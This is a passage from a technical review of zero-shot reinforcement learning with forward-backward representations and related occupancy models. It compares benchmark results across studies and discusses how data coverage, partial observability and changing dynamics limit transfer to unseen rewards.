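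2. Train a policy to choose actions that the critic values highly, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

GPI would take the maximum over intentions in the first step, but there are infinitely many intentions, so Zheng and colleagues use an expectile loss instead. This loss weights errors more heavily when the critic's prediction is too low. With a weight of 0.9 for those errors and 0.1 for predictions that are too high, the critic's prediction ends up well above the mean over intentions. In the corridor with the reward in cell 1, going left from cell 3 is worth 0 if the agent then intends to go right and 9 if it intends to keep going left. If both intentions are equally likely, the mean is 4.5 and the expectile is 8.1.

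On two tasks, this version scored 44% higher than ordinary GPI over 32 sampled intentions, with an eighth of the variance. However, the expectile loss treats a lucky set of 16 samples the same as a good intention, so noise pushes the critic's values up. The penalty for departing from recorded actions limits the resulting harm.

The critic also makes it easier to improve a policy with continuous actions, which requires computing how a small change in the action would change the value. With a flow model alone, this means differentiating through every step of the solver, which takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Differentiating through the critic avoids both problems.

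Uhrich and colleagues remove the critic by using their TD-Drift model, which generates a future state x = f(ε | s, a, z) in one network pass. The slope of the value with respect to the action is then

∇_a Q̂ = 1/[(1−γ)N] · Σ_i ∇r̂(x_i) · ∂f(ε_i | s, a, z)/∂a.

The last factor shows how each predicted state would move if the action changed slightly. The factor before it shows how the predicted reward would change with that move. In most domains the method draws ten random intentions, keeps the one with the highest value, and follows its slope. A simpler variant has no intentions and models only the average behaviour in the data, so it amounts to one-step policy improvement.

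InFOM and direct extraction both train a policy on labelled data for each new task, so their scores are not evidence of zero-shot control. Their pretraining is meant to make this later learning faster.

### How the trained policies compare

Uhrich and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated bodies with four tasks each. They trained the occupancy models on 1 million exploratory transitions without rewards, and the policies on 500,000 transitions with rewards. For reference, they also included FB and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

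| Domain | Behaviour cloning | FB | InFOM | Direct, without intentions | Direct, with intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 142 | 631 | 305 | 266 | 331 |
| Walker | 232 | 780 | 364 | 390 | 474 |
| Quadruped | 501 | 601 | 458 | 682 | 592 |
| Jaco arm | 3 | 2 | 175 | 161 | 201 |
| Mean | 220 | 503 | 326 | 375 | 400 |

FB has the highest mean score although it does not train a policy for each task. Its mean is high because it scored far above the other methods on Cheetah and Walker. It scored almost zero on Jaco's sparse-reward tasks, so the mean depends heavily on which bodies the benchmark includes. FB's scores also vary between papers. On Walker's walking task, it scored 886 here and 589 in the 2025 experiments of Farebrother and colleagues.

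The gap between FB and the generative models was widest on tasks that require sustained, coordinated movement. On Cheetah's running task, FB scored 469 and direct extraction with intentions scored 81. The limit of one-step improvement is a likely reason, because the generative models here predict only exploratory behaviour, while running fast takes hundreds of good actions in succession. FB can produce such sequences because it trains policies that keep pursuing the task. The penalty for departing from recorded actions probably constrains the trained policies further, since those actions came from an agent looking for novelty.

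Direct extraction matched or outscored the critic in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 50%. The exception was Cheetah without intentions, where the critic scored 295 and direct extraction 266. Direct extraction also made policy training 2.4 times as fast as with the flow models. Replacing InFOM's flow model with a drifting model while keeping the critic raised the mean return by 14%. These margins may somewhat overstate the drifting models' advantage, because Uhrich and colleagues tuned several of those models' settings on the tasks they report, whereas for InFOM they tuned only the discount and took the other settings from Zheng and colleagues.

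The two groups' results differ on whether intentions help. When Zheng and colleagues removed them on two tasks, a Quadruped jump and a manipulation task, the results were clearly worse. In Uhrich and colleagues' runs, intentions also helped the flow model on the Quadruped jump, raising its return from 481 to 561. But they lowered its score on Walker from 466 to 364, and its average across all four domains was slightly better without them. Uhrich and colleagues' drifting model worked best when a strong penalty kept the inferred intentions close to random noise, which means they could carry little information.

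The data may explain part of this disagreement. The intentions are meant for logs from many people, but Uhrich and colleagues used transitions from a single exploring agent in their tests. Such data may contain few distinct intentions. They did not test demonstrations or other purposeful recordings, where separating the behaviours should be more useful.

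## Benchmark evidence on transfer to unseen rewards

FB's scores differ so much between papers that they are hard to interpret without knowing how researchers obtained them.

### The usual test

A typical test of zero-shot control has four steps:

1. Pretrain a model on recorded transitions without rewards.
2. Reveal a reward, usually by attaching scores to a sample of recorded transitions.
3. Compute the task vector and run the policy it selects, with no further training.
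4. Compare the reward collected with a reference, ideally an agent trained for that reward on the same data.

The result measures control only, not the accuracy of the agent's value estimates.

Most experiments take their data from two public collections, ExORL and OGBench. ExORL contains recordings of agents exploring without a task while controlling simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. The most widely used recordings come from random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching states where a prediction network still makes large errors. The table gives the settings that Zheng and colleagues used in 2026 to test one-step FB, the variant that models only the behaviour policy.

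| | ExORL | OGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Exploring agent (RND) | Expert with added noise |
| Transitions for pretraining | 5 million | 1 million |
| Further transitions that reveal the reward | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks per domain | 4 | 5 |
| Discount | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Score | Total reward per episode, at most 1,000 (250 for Jaco) | Percentage of successful episodes |

The OGBench data comes from a goal-directed agent, so it already contains competent movement towards goals. The ExORL data comes from agents that explored without a goal, but most ExORL tasks are easier to specify. The rewards for Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped give partial credit at most steps, while those for the Jaco arm are sparse.

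The number of scored transitions matters most for sparse rewards. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 for most tasks, a tenth of the number used for the table. If one recorded state in a thousand has a reward, 10,000 transitions contain about ten rewarded states and 100,000 contain about a hundred. The task vector is an average over those states, so with only ten it can vary a lot between samples.

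The agent may also receive a different reward from the one that determines its score. For FB and one-step FB, Zheng and colleagues multiplied each reward r by a weight proportional to exp(τr) before computing the task vector. Apart from scale, this gives the task vector for r·exp(τr), which favours the highest rewards much more strongly. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at every step, while another earns 1 on 40% of steps and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average under the original reward, 0.5 per step against 0.4. Under the weighted reward with τ = 10, the value Zheng and colleagues used for FB on all four ExORL domains, the second's average is about 119 times the first's. One-step FB's scores did not depend much on τ in their tests, so such conflicts may be rare on these tasks.

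### What "unseen" covers

Only the rewards are new to the model. The robot has the same body and obeys the same physics as in pretraining. The rewards are also few and hand-designed. Cheetah's four tasks, for example, are walking and running, each forwards and backwards. Doing well on all four is much weaker evidence of transfer than doing well on four rewards drawn at random from everything the robot could be asked to do.

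Most of these tasks reward broad properties of movement, such as speed or posture, which suits low-rank models. The benchmark would not reveal a failure on rewards that depend on fine detail.

Uhrich and colleagues tuned settings on the tasks they report, and Zheng and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each domain. Someone deploying a pretrained agent cannot tune it on unknown future tasks, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A stricter test would use separate rewards for choosing settings and reporting results.

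### The first systematic comparison

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad test of these methods. They compared FB with ten ways of choosing features for successor features on 13 tasks: twelve locomotion tasks for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, and one maze task with 20 goals to reach. They trained each method on three ExORL datasets, gathered by the exploration methods RND, APS and Proto, with ten random seeds for each setting. The exception was APS, which was also one of the ten feature methods and could train only on its own data, so there were 403 combinations of method, task and dataset.

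As a reference, they trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on each dataset with the rewards added. They expressed each zero-shot score as a percentage of this offline TD3 score, averaged the percentages over the tasks in each environment, and then averaged the results over the four environments.

FB reached 81% overall and 85% on the RND data. Laplacian features, which change slowly along recorded paths, came second with 74% overall and 78% on the Proto data. Only these two methods did consistently well across tasks and datasets. Features from inverse and forward models did well on Walker and Cheetah but failed in the maze. On Quadruped, many methods did well, even successor features built on a random, untrained network.

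The maze's single task counts as much in the average as all four tasks for one of the walking bodies, so a method that matched TD3 on all twelve locomotion tasks but scored nothing in the maze would get 75%. The overall ranking therefore favors methods that can handle both locomotion and goal reaching, and the separate scores are more useful to someone who only needs locomotion.

The percentages also don't show how well the robot moved in absolute terms. Offline TD3 did badly on all the Quadruped tasks with the Proto data, so a zero-shot agent that did equally badly would score 100%. The percentages are still a good measure of how much an agent loses by not knowing the reward in advance. FB's average of 81% means it lost about a fifth of what training for each task would have achieved, which is modest for an agent that can take on a new task immediately.

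In the same study, APS did poorly as a zero-shot agent, but the data it collected while exploring were about as useful to other methods as the data RND collected. Touati and colleagues caution that the experiments were small in scale and all the environments were deterministic, so the ranking might change in environments with random outcomes.

### Ten domains in 2026

Zheng and colleagues' comparison is less favorable to FB. They reimplemented several methods in one codebase and tested them on four ExORL domains and six OGBench domains, two of which give the agent camera images instead of exact states. The methods included HILP, which learns a map of travel times; ICVF, which learns features by predicting which states an agent passes through on the way to a given goal; and BYOL-γ, which trains the features of a state to predict those of a later state.

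The table gives average returns for the first four domains and success rates in percent for the rest. The averages cover eight training runs, or four for the image domains.

| Domain | Laplacian | BYOL-γ | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 227 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 127 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 462 | 496 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
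| Jaco arm | 3 | 3 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Ant, large maze | 9 | 21 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 3 | 16 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Single cube | 6 | 13 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 4 | 15 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Single cube, images | – | 11 | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Drawer, window and cube, images | – | 3 | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

No method does well in all ten domains. One-step FB scores 645 on Quadruped, compared with FB's 246, but in the single-cube task it almost never moves the cube to its target. HILP succeeds at that task 30% of the time but comes last on Cheetah. One-step FB is within 5% of the best score in five of the ten domains, although Zheng and colleagues count six.

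They suggest that FB and one-step FB do poorly on the OGBench tasks with exact states because a reward for reaching one goal reduces the task vector to a single backward vector. HILP and ICVF instead learn how far apart states are, which is directly useful for reaching a goal. This may be part of the explanation, but the goal-type reward cannot account for the whole problem, because one-step FB's success rate on the cube task was 14% with images and 3% with exact states. The image and exact-state versions also use different tuned settings.

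Every method in the table is weak at zero-shot manipulation. Even HILP's 30% is low for moving one object, given that the data came from a noisy expert. The methods do just as poorly on Jaco, where the best score is 23 out of 250, whereas policies trained on labelled data reached 201 in Uhrich and colleagues' experiments. Exploratory data is therefore enough to learn the task, but these methods did not produce a good policy without training on the reward.

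Zheng and colleagues report in the table's caption that one-step FB outperforms FB by 1.4 times on average, which matches the mean of the ten domain ratios, 1.43. In the abstract, they report an average improvement of 24% but do not define the average. The domain scores are a better guide than either number. In the mean ratio, the change from 2% to 3% on the single cube counts as a 50% gain, and the mean falls to 1.18 without Quadruped and Jaco.

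### Do low scores reflect the method?

Laplacian features, which came second in Touati and colleagues' study, do badly in this table. On the four ExORL domains, they score close to behaviour cloning, which scored 232, 142, 501 and 3 in Uhrich and colleagues' experiments. BYOL-γ's scores are similar.

The tuning explains this resemblance. Zheng and colleagues trained the policies with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions and tuned its strength for each method. On ExORL, the best setting was 0 for FB and one-step FB, but 10 or 30 for Laplacian features. With such a strong penalty, a policy mostly imitates the exploring agent and depends little on the task vector.

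The settings tried for Laplacian features did not include 0 but went down to 0.3. If tuning still selected 10 or 30, policies that moved further from the data must have done worse. The features or the policy training evidently failed in this setup, though they had worked in the earlier one, so these scores are weak evidence against Laplacian features in general.

FB's score of 246 on Quadruped raises a similar concern because it is less than half of what behaviour cloning earned there. Exploratory behaviour already collects a lot of reward on Quadruped, where imitation scored 696 on standing and 616 on jumping. This may also explain why random features looked good in the first study. An FB agent that scores well below imitation has made performance worse, which is a more serious failure than not transferring. One-step FB's 399-point lead is real within this codebase, but much of it comes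 from an unusually bad result for FB.

The comparison also included *TD-JEPA*, which learns its features together with the predictions of their future sums. It scored 316 on Walker, succeeded 8% of the time on the single cube, and reached 11% on the image version of the drawer, window and cube tasks. One-step FB did better on Walker and the image-based tasks but worse on the single cube. Zheng and colleagues used their own reimplementation of TD-JEPA, so its results here may not reflect what the original code can achieve.

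### Why FB's scores disagree

Uhrich and colleagues also ran FB on the four ExORL domains, with the same tasks and the same kind of exploratory data. Their scores were about twice as high on the three locomotion domains.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Uhrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 780 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 631 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 601 |
| Jaco | 10 | 2 |
| Pretraining transitions | 5 million | 1 million for the generative models; not stated separately for FB |
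| Code | Based on OGBench's, with FB adapted from an earlier humanoid project | *TD-JEPA*'s |
| Discount | 0.98 | 0.98 and 0.99 tried for Jaco |
| Settings tuned for FB | Imitation penalty, normalisation of B, reward weighting | Normalisation of B, and the discount for Jaco |
| Training runs | 8 | 5 |

Chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gap. The Walker averages differ by 380, while their standard errors are about 14 in Zheng and colleagues' runs and 12 in Uhrich and colleagues'. The gap appears on every Walker task. On flipping, FB scored 277 in one study and 926 in the other, and on walking it scored 506 and 886. Farebrother and colleagues reported a walking score between these two, 589.

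The amount of data is also unlikely to be the cause, since the lower scores came from the study with the larger dataset, 5 million transitions. More data usually helps, although a longer recording also contains a different mix of exploratory behaviour. Insufficient tuning is also unlikely, because Zheng and colleagues adjusted more of FB's settings than Uhrich and colleagues did and tried a similar range for the normalisation. Their discount of 0.98 was also among the values that Uhrich and colleagues tried on Jaco.

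The remaining possible causes are implementation details, such as the network design, how quickly the target networks update, and how rewards are converted into task vectors. Neither study varied these one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. A direct test would be to run FB and one-step FB in both codebases on the same dataset, with the same number of reward-labeled transitions.

Until someone does this, scores from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods. Uhrich and colleagues' ordinary FB scores higher than Zheng and colleagues' one-step FB on Walker (780 to 379) and Cheetah (631 to 378), and only slightly lower on Quadruped (601 to 645). These scores don't overturn the conclusion that one-step FB is the stronger method, because one-step FB might also score much higher in Uhrich and colleagues' codebase. The comparison shows that the implementation can affect scores more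 than the choice between these two methods.

The two studies agree more closely on some results. FB fails on Jaco in both, so the failure is less likely to come from one implementation. In the large ant maze, FB succeeded 25% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' runs and 21% in Stojanovic and Proutiere's.

### A humanoid trained with human motion

The bodies in ExORL are simple compared with a humanoid, which has many joints and falls over easily. Random exploration rarely produces useful movement on such a body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, therefore supplemented FB with practice in the simulator during pretraining and with AMASS, a large collection of human motion-capture recordings. The recordings contain body positions but no actions, rewards or task labels.

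The simulated body has 24 rigid parts, of which 23 are driven. The method, called FB-CPR, steers its policies towards human movement as follows:

1. Represent each recorded motion by a task vector, computed as the average backward vector of its states.
2. Run policies π_z in the simulator and store the transitions.
3. Train a discriminator D(s, z) to distinguish states from the human recordings from states that the policies visit, given the task vector.
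4. Use log[D/(1−D)] as a reward for resembling the recordings, and train a critic Q to predict its discounted sum.
5. Train the policy to choose actions with a high value of F(s, a, z)ᵀz + αQ(s, a, z), while F and B continue to learn from the stored transitions.

For an ideal discriminator, D/(1−D) is how often a state occurs with that task vector in the recordings divided by how often it does under the policies. If a state is four times as common in the recordings, D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it is four times as common under the policies, the reward is about −1.39. This reward pushes each policy towards the movements people make in similar tasks. Matching the motions separately for each task vector also prevents a policy from earning a high discriminator reward with movements that belong to a different task.

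The trained model, Meta Motivo, accepts a reward, a target pose or a motion to imitate. FB's usual formulas turn rewards and poses into task vectors, and the average in step 1 does the same for motions. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and outperformed model-based methods and other unsupervised ones. It needed no planning or further training for each instruction.

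This is good evidence that the FB approach can work on a body much harder to control than those in ExORL. It is weaker evidence about learning from a fixed reward-free dataset, because the agent collected its own transitions and could correct its mistakes by practising. Only the reward instructions test transfer to unseen rewards, and the motion data make some of those rewards much easier than others. The discriminator helps with tasks that people perform in the recordings, but may penalise tasks that require unnatural movement.

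The extra term also removes FB's guarantee of an optimal policy, even with an exact occupancy model, because a positive α makes the policy maximise a mixture of task reward and resemblance to human motion. The forward vectors can still evaluate the resulting policies, because they predict the occupancy of π_z whether or not it is optimal. For robots and animated characters, giving up some reward for natural movement may be worthwhile.

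### From simulation to a real robot

A real robot adds another difficulty because its motors and ground contacts never match the simulator exactly. An earlier project, BFM-Zero, transferred this approach to a physical humanoid using motion capture. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* extends it to a four-legged robot, for which large motion-capture datasets are not available. Its method, FB-MEBE, starts without a dataset and collects all its transitions in simulation during training.

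Ordinary FB did badly in this setting. The agent explored by following random task vectors, but these mostly produced a narrow range of movements. FB then trained on those movements and learned policies that were no more varied. The robot also dragged its feet, which made the policies unsuitable for real hardware.

Adding a critic that rewards natural movement reduced the foot dragging but made exploration worse. The likely reason is that standing still satisfies such a critic, so the robot had less incentive to try anything new. FB-MEBE keeps the critic and changes how the agent chooses what to practise. It estimates how densely the stored data cover each state, then selects goal states with weight

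(q(s) + ε)^(−β),

where q(s) is the estimated density, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and β controls how strongly the agent prefers rare states. With β = 1 and a negligible ε, a state with a hundredth of the density gets a hundred times the weight. The agent sets z = B(s) for the chosen state and follows that policy, which should take it towards unfamiliar behaviour. As those behaviours become common in the data, their weight falls and the agent moves on to others.

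In simulation, FB-MEBE outperformed the other exploration strategies on a range of locomotion tasks. Its policies then ran on the physical robot without fine-tuning, with the reward supplied only after pretraining. This was the first time FB had worked on a real robot without outside data, and it shows that FB does not inherently need motion capture.

The result still depends on human knowledge about the robot. The hand-designed reward for natural movement shapes every policy during pretraining, although it does not specify the later tasks. Its designers had to decide in advance which movements were acceptable, so a new task that required other movements, such as deliberately dragging a foot, would conflict with this reward.

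## How data coverage and environment changes limit transfer

Most benchmark scores so far come from models trained on data collected by agents that explored on purpose. Logs from a factory or a heating system are less varied because their controllers repeated a few sensible routines. These logs can lack certain actions, whole regions of states, or both. A better training rule can limit the harm from missing actions, but no rule can determine what happens in a region that no recorded transition reaches.

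### How a missing action does damage

Take the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in cell 3, and delete the transition in which the agent moves left from cell 3. The data still contain everything this task needs, since going right and staying there is worth 10 from cell 3. Stepping left and coming back is worth only 9, but the network has no example of that move and has to extrapolate. If it guesses 12, the error spreads as follows:

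1. The policy picks the action with the highest predicted value, so in cell 3 it goes left.
2. Bootstrapping uses the policy's next action, so the target for moving right from cell 2 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 instead of 10.
3. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 bootstraps from 11.8, so its target becomes 10.6 instead of 9.
4. No recorded transition starts with a left move from cell 3, so nothing corrects the 12.

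The resulting agent keeps stepping out of cell 3 and back in, which is worth 4.7 from cell 3.

A guess of 8 would have done no harm here, because the policy would have ignored the action. Choosing the maximum therefore favours overestimates. The guess can also grow during training, since networks extrapolate from nearby values. If the network always rates the unseen move 2 higher than the recorded one, the recorded move's value v settles where v = 1 + 0.9(v + 2), which gives 28, although no policy can earn more than 10. An agent that could act would try the move and correct its estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed log can't.

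FB is especially vulnerable to errors on unseen actions because it trains a policy for every task vector. The forward vector for an unseen action can be wrong in many dimensions, and each policy favours actions whose errors raise the predicted value for its own task. Falsely predicted visits to cell 1 don't affect the task of reaching cell 3, but they mislead the policy for reaching cell 1. All these policies share the same networks, so inflated targets for one task vector also change the predictions for others. The inflated targets also distort the backward vectors, which then give a wrong task vector for a new reward.

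*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) reports that in a maze, FB's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, while the rewards it collected stayed low. Broad data do not remove the problem completely. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports that when FB was trained on Walker's RND data, many of its predicted occupancies were negative and others were enormous.

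### Penalising unseen actions

Jeen and colleagues borrowed a remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning one task from a fixed dataset. Their value-conservative version, VC-FB, adds a penalty to the FB loss:

L(F, B) + α · ( E[F(s, ã, z)ᵀz] − E[F(s, a, z)ᵀz] − H(μ) ).

Here a is the recorded action, and ã is drawn from a distribution μ that favours actions with high predicted values. The entropy H(μ) keeps μ from concentrating on a single action. The first average lowers the values of the actions μ favours, whether or not the data contain them, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. In the corridor, a strong enough penalty lowers the 12 to below 10, and the agent stays in cell 3. Fixed values of α gave fragile results, so Jeen and colleagues adjust α during training.

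The measure-conservative version, MC-FB, replaces the final z in both averages with B(x) for a random recorded state x, so it lowers the predicted visits to recorded states after an unseen action. This lowers the action's value only if rewards are never negative, which Jeen and colleagues assume. If the reward were −1 at every step, an action with no predicted visits would have a value of 0, which is higher than any action's true value.

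In a maze experiment that isolates the effect of missing actions, Jeen and colleagues removed every leftward action from the RND data. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. VC-FB reached both, while FB reached neither.

The main test used 17 tasks in four domains and random subsets of 100,000 transitions from three ExORL datasets. RND supplied the most useful data, followed by DIAYN (an agent that learns distinguishable skills) and then an agent acting at random. FB's score, an average over the middle half of results, fell from 256 on the full datasets to 99 on the subsets. VC-FB scored 148, recovering a little under a third of the loss, and MC-FB scored 136. On the RND subsets, VC-FB's score was 2.5 times FB's.

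CQL also trained on these subsets, with each task's rewards included. VC-FB outscored CQL by 20%, while plain FB reached about 80% of CQL's score. Much of FB's drop is therefore probably due to the limited data in the small datasets rather than to training without rewards.

VC-FB may have done better than MC-FB because it applies its penalty across all the task vectors used in training, while MC-FB uses the backward vectors of recorded states, which cover fewer tasks when data are scarce. Jeen and colleagues tested this explanation with a third version that took all its task vectors from recorded states. It scored 108, as expected under this explanation.

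Narrow data, recorded from agents that pursued a single task, are harder still. On that task, FB reached only 10% of CQL's score, while VC-FB reached about 68% and MC-FB about 56%. These results show how well the methods recover the behaviour the data were collected for, not whether they transfer to other tasks.

### Where the data contain no answer

The penalties cannot make up for missing states. If the corridor log has no visits to cell 3, no calculation from the log can show whether a reward there is reachable. The task vector is an average over recorded states, so a reward in cell 3 alone gives a task vector of zero. Only more data or outside knowledge about the environment can supply the missing information.

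The random agent's data come closest to this situation. On its 100,000-transition subsets, every method did about equally badly outside the Jaco arm, even CQL, which was given the rewards. The full random dataset helped little. FB scored 111 on it, compared with 389 on the full RND dataset, and MC-FB scored only 133. CQL's failure despite having the rewards suggests that the data lacked most of the necessary experience. On the Jaco arm, CQL did better than the zero-shot methods, so a zero-shot failure alone does not prove that the experience was missing.

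### Learning values from recorded actions only

BREEZE, the method of Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, avoids the overestimated values instead of pushing them down. It learns a separate value for each state,

V(s, z) ≈ the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz among actions recorded in s,

using an expectile loss that weights errors 99 times as heavily when V is too low. V then replaces the policy's choice in FB's additional value loss:

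( F(s, a, z)ᵀz − B(s′)ᵀE_ρ[BBᵀ]⁻¹z − γ V(s′, z) )².

In the corridor, "right" is the only recorded action in cell 3, so this target never uses the false 12.

The main occupancy loss still uses next actions from the policy, so BREEZE also keeps the policy close to the data. It trains a diffusion model to reproduce recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(α · advantage). BREEZE sets α to 0.05, so an action with an advantage 20 points higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. When acting, the agent samples several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. BREEZE also replaces FB's simple networks with attention-based ones.

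The table gives the averages of the scores that Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues report for Walker, Quadruped and Jaco, each with four exploratory datasets.

| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| VC-FB | 341 | 211 |
| MC-FB | 368 | 198 |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

With 100,000 transitions, BREEZE outscored FB in 11 of the 12 combinations. The penalties produced average gains of 9% and 2%, compared with 50% and 37% in the original study. The two studies used different domains and datasets, which may explain part of the difference. On the full data, VC-FB scored below FB in 10 of the 12 combinations, mostly by less than the variation between runs, whereas Jeen and colleagues had found a small gain.

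It is unclear how much of BREEZE's advantage comes from avoiding unseen actions. In a test on six full datasets, its average score fell from 495 to 417 without the diffusion policy and to 460 without the attention networks, but no test removed only the new value target. The reported scores are probably optimistic for every method because they come from the point in training where each method did best on the test tasks.

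Better features may also help. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo et al. train features to predict the next state's features and add a term that keeps them diverse. They report that this method works on low-coverage data where earlier methods diverge.

### Choosing which tasks to practise

The data also show which behaviours are possible, and this can guide the choice of training tasks. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most random task vectors teach the agent little. With ψ^π for the successor features of policy π, averaged over starting states, its return for task z is (ψ^π)ᵀz. Averaged over random unit vectors z, the variance of this return between policies is

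(λ₁ + … + λ_d) / d,

where the λs are the variances of ψ^π along its d main directions. If behaviours differ in ten directions, each with a variance of 5, the average is 1 for d = 50 and only 0.05 for d = 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same reward, and training noise can hide the difference. Lengthening z, as FB does, enlarges the noise along with the signal.

Their remedy takes task vectors from recorded behaviour:

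1. Cut about 10,000 pieces of random length from the recorded trajectories.
2. Add up the discounted features along each piece and scale the result to length 1. This gives the task vector for which that piece earns the most.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it.

The method therefore needs trajectories, not just separate transitions. Bendib and colleagues tested it with seven ways of learning features on the RND data for Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, and the average gain was 20%. In a comparison of sampling rules, it raised scores from 464 to 579 on Cheetah, from 560 to 611 on Walker and from 634 to 704 on Quadruped. With uniform sampling, performance on Cheetah and Walker almost collapsed at 750 dimensions or more, while the method stayed fairly stable. More dimensions let FB represent occupancy more exactly, but they may help only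 if the training tasks are chosen well.

The comparison may overstate the gain for FB because the baseline drew all its task vectors uniformly. FB usually draws half of them from the backward vectors of recorded states, which already ties training to the data. The method also concentrates training on the recorded data, so Bendib and colleagues warn that it may neglect behaviours that are possible but rarely recorded. The benchmark tasks are ordinary movements such as walking and jumping, so they would hardly reveal this problem.

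### When the agent sees only part of the state

Occupancy models assume that the state contains everything relevant to the future. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes two ways FB fails when the state lacks some of this information. Poor observations lead to inaccurate estimates of where the agent is and what will follow when the forward network and policy receive them, and the agent computes the wrong task vector when the backward network does.

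The experiments tested both failures together by adding random noise to the states or blanking out 20% of them. One remedy gave FB the last four observations and actions. The other, FB-M, gave each network a recurrent memory of the last 32 steps. The table shows average scores over four tasks, with the score of FB trained on exact states for reference.

| Body and disturbance | FB | Last four steps | FB-M | Exact states |
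|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, blanked | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Quadruped, blanked | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Walker, blanked | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |

Memory nearly solved the problem on Quadruped but did not beat plain FB on Cheetah. More information about the past is evidently not enough if training cannot use it well. Training collapsed when both the forward and backward networks used transformers instead of recurrent networks. FB-M also took about 20 hours to train, compared with six for FB.

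Camera images pose a related problem, since a single image shows positions but not speeds, and one object can hide another. Evidence on images is limited. In the one-step FB group's 2026 comparison, HILP did worse on the single-cube task with images than with exact states, while FB did better with images. Differences in tuning make the cause unclear.

### When the environment itself changes

An occupancy model has the transition probabilities built into its predictions, so if they change, the predictions can be wrong even when the reward stays the same. In the corridor with rewards (2, 0, 5), the best plan from cell 1 is to go right, which is worth 45. If a door closes between cells 2 and 3, an agent with a perfect model of the old corridor still walks to cell 2 and keeps trying to move right forever. It earns nothing there, while staying in cell 1 would be worth 20.

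Even small changes in the transition dynamics can matter, because they affect values in the same way as errors in a one-step model. The possible harm therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, a change of 0.001 in total variation in each transition distribution can shift a value by about 10, and a change of 0.01 can shift it by about 100, the largest possible value.

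Training on several environments doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose half the data come from the open corridor and half from the closed one, and the state doesn't show which corridor the agent is in. The model learns that each push from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.5, so the estimated value of going right from cell 1 is about 41. But if the door is closed, it stays closed, and the agent again pushes forever. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found this kind of averaging when they trained FB on mazes with different layouts. FB did no better than random behaviour, even in layouts from the training data.

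Belief-FB addresses this by using a transformer to turn a short reward-free recording from the current environment into a context vector h, which it adds as an input to the forward network. Rotation-FB also draws each environment's training task vectors from around that environment's h, so different environments use different parts of the task space. The table shows scores in environments absent from training. "Known label" is FB given an identification number for each environment.

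| Method | Four rooms | Point in a maze | Ant in wind | Objects with low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| Known label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The labelled version scored 0.90 in the four-room layouts it had trained on, so it could tell known environments apart, but it had no way to interpret a new label. Belief-FB infers the relevant properties from a recording of experience in the new environment. In the mazes, this recording had to cover about one full episode of 100 steps. The agent needs no reward or retraining, but it must explore first, and Bobrin and colleagues note that random exploration may not be enough in more complex environments.

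Memory can do something similar while the agent performs the task. Jeen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on robots whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the normal values. When tested at the normal values, plain FB matched FB trained at those values on Cheetah and Walker. At twice the normal values, plain FB scored 369 on Cheetah, 333 on Quadruped and 316 on Walker, while FB-M, which adds memory, scored 586, 704 and 478. Averaging over training environments probably does little harm when the new robot's mass and damping lie between the training values, but averaging two maze layouts does not produce a usable maze.

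### Adjusting the task vector after the reward is known

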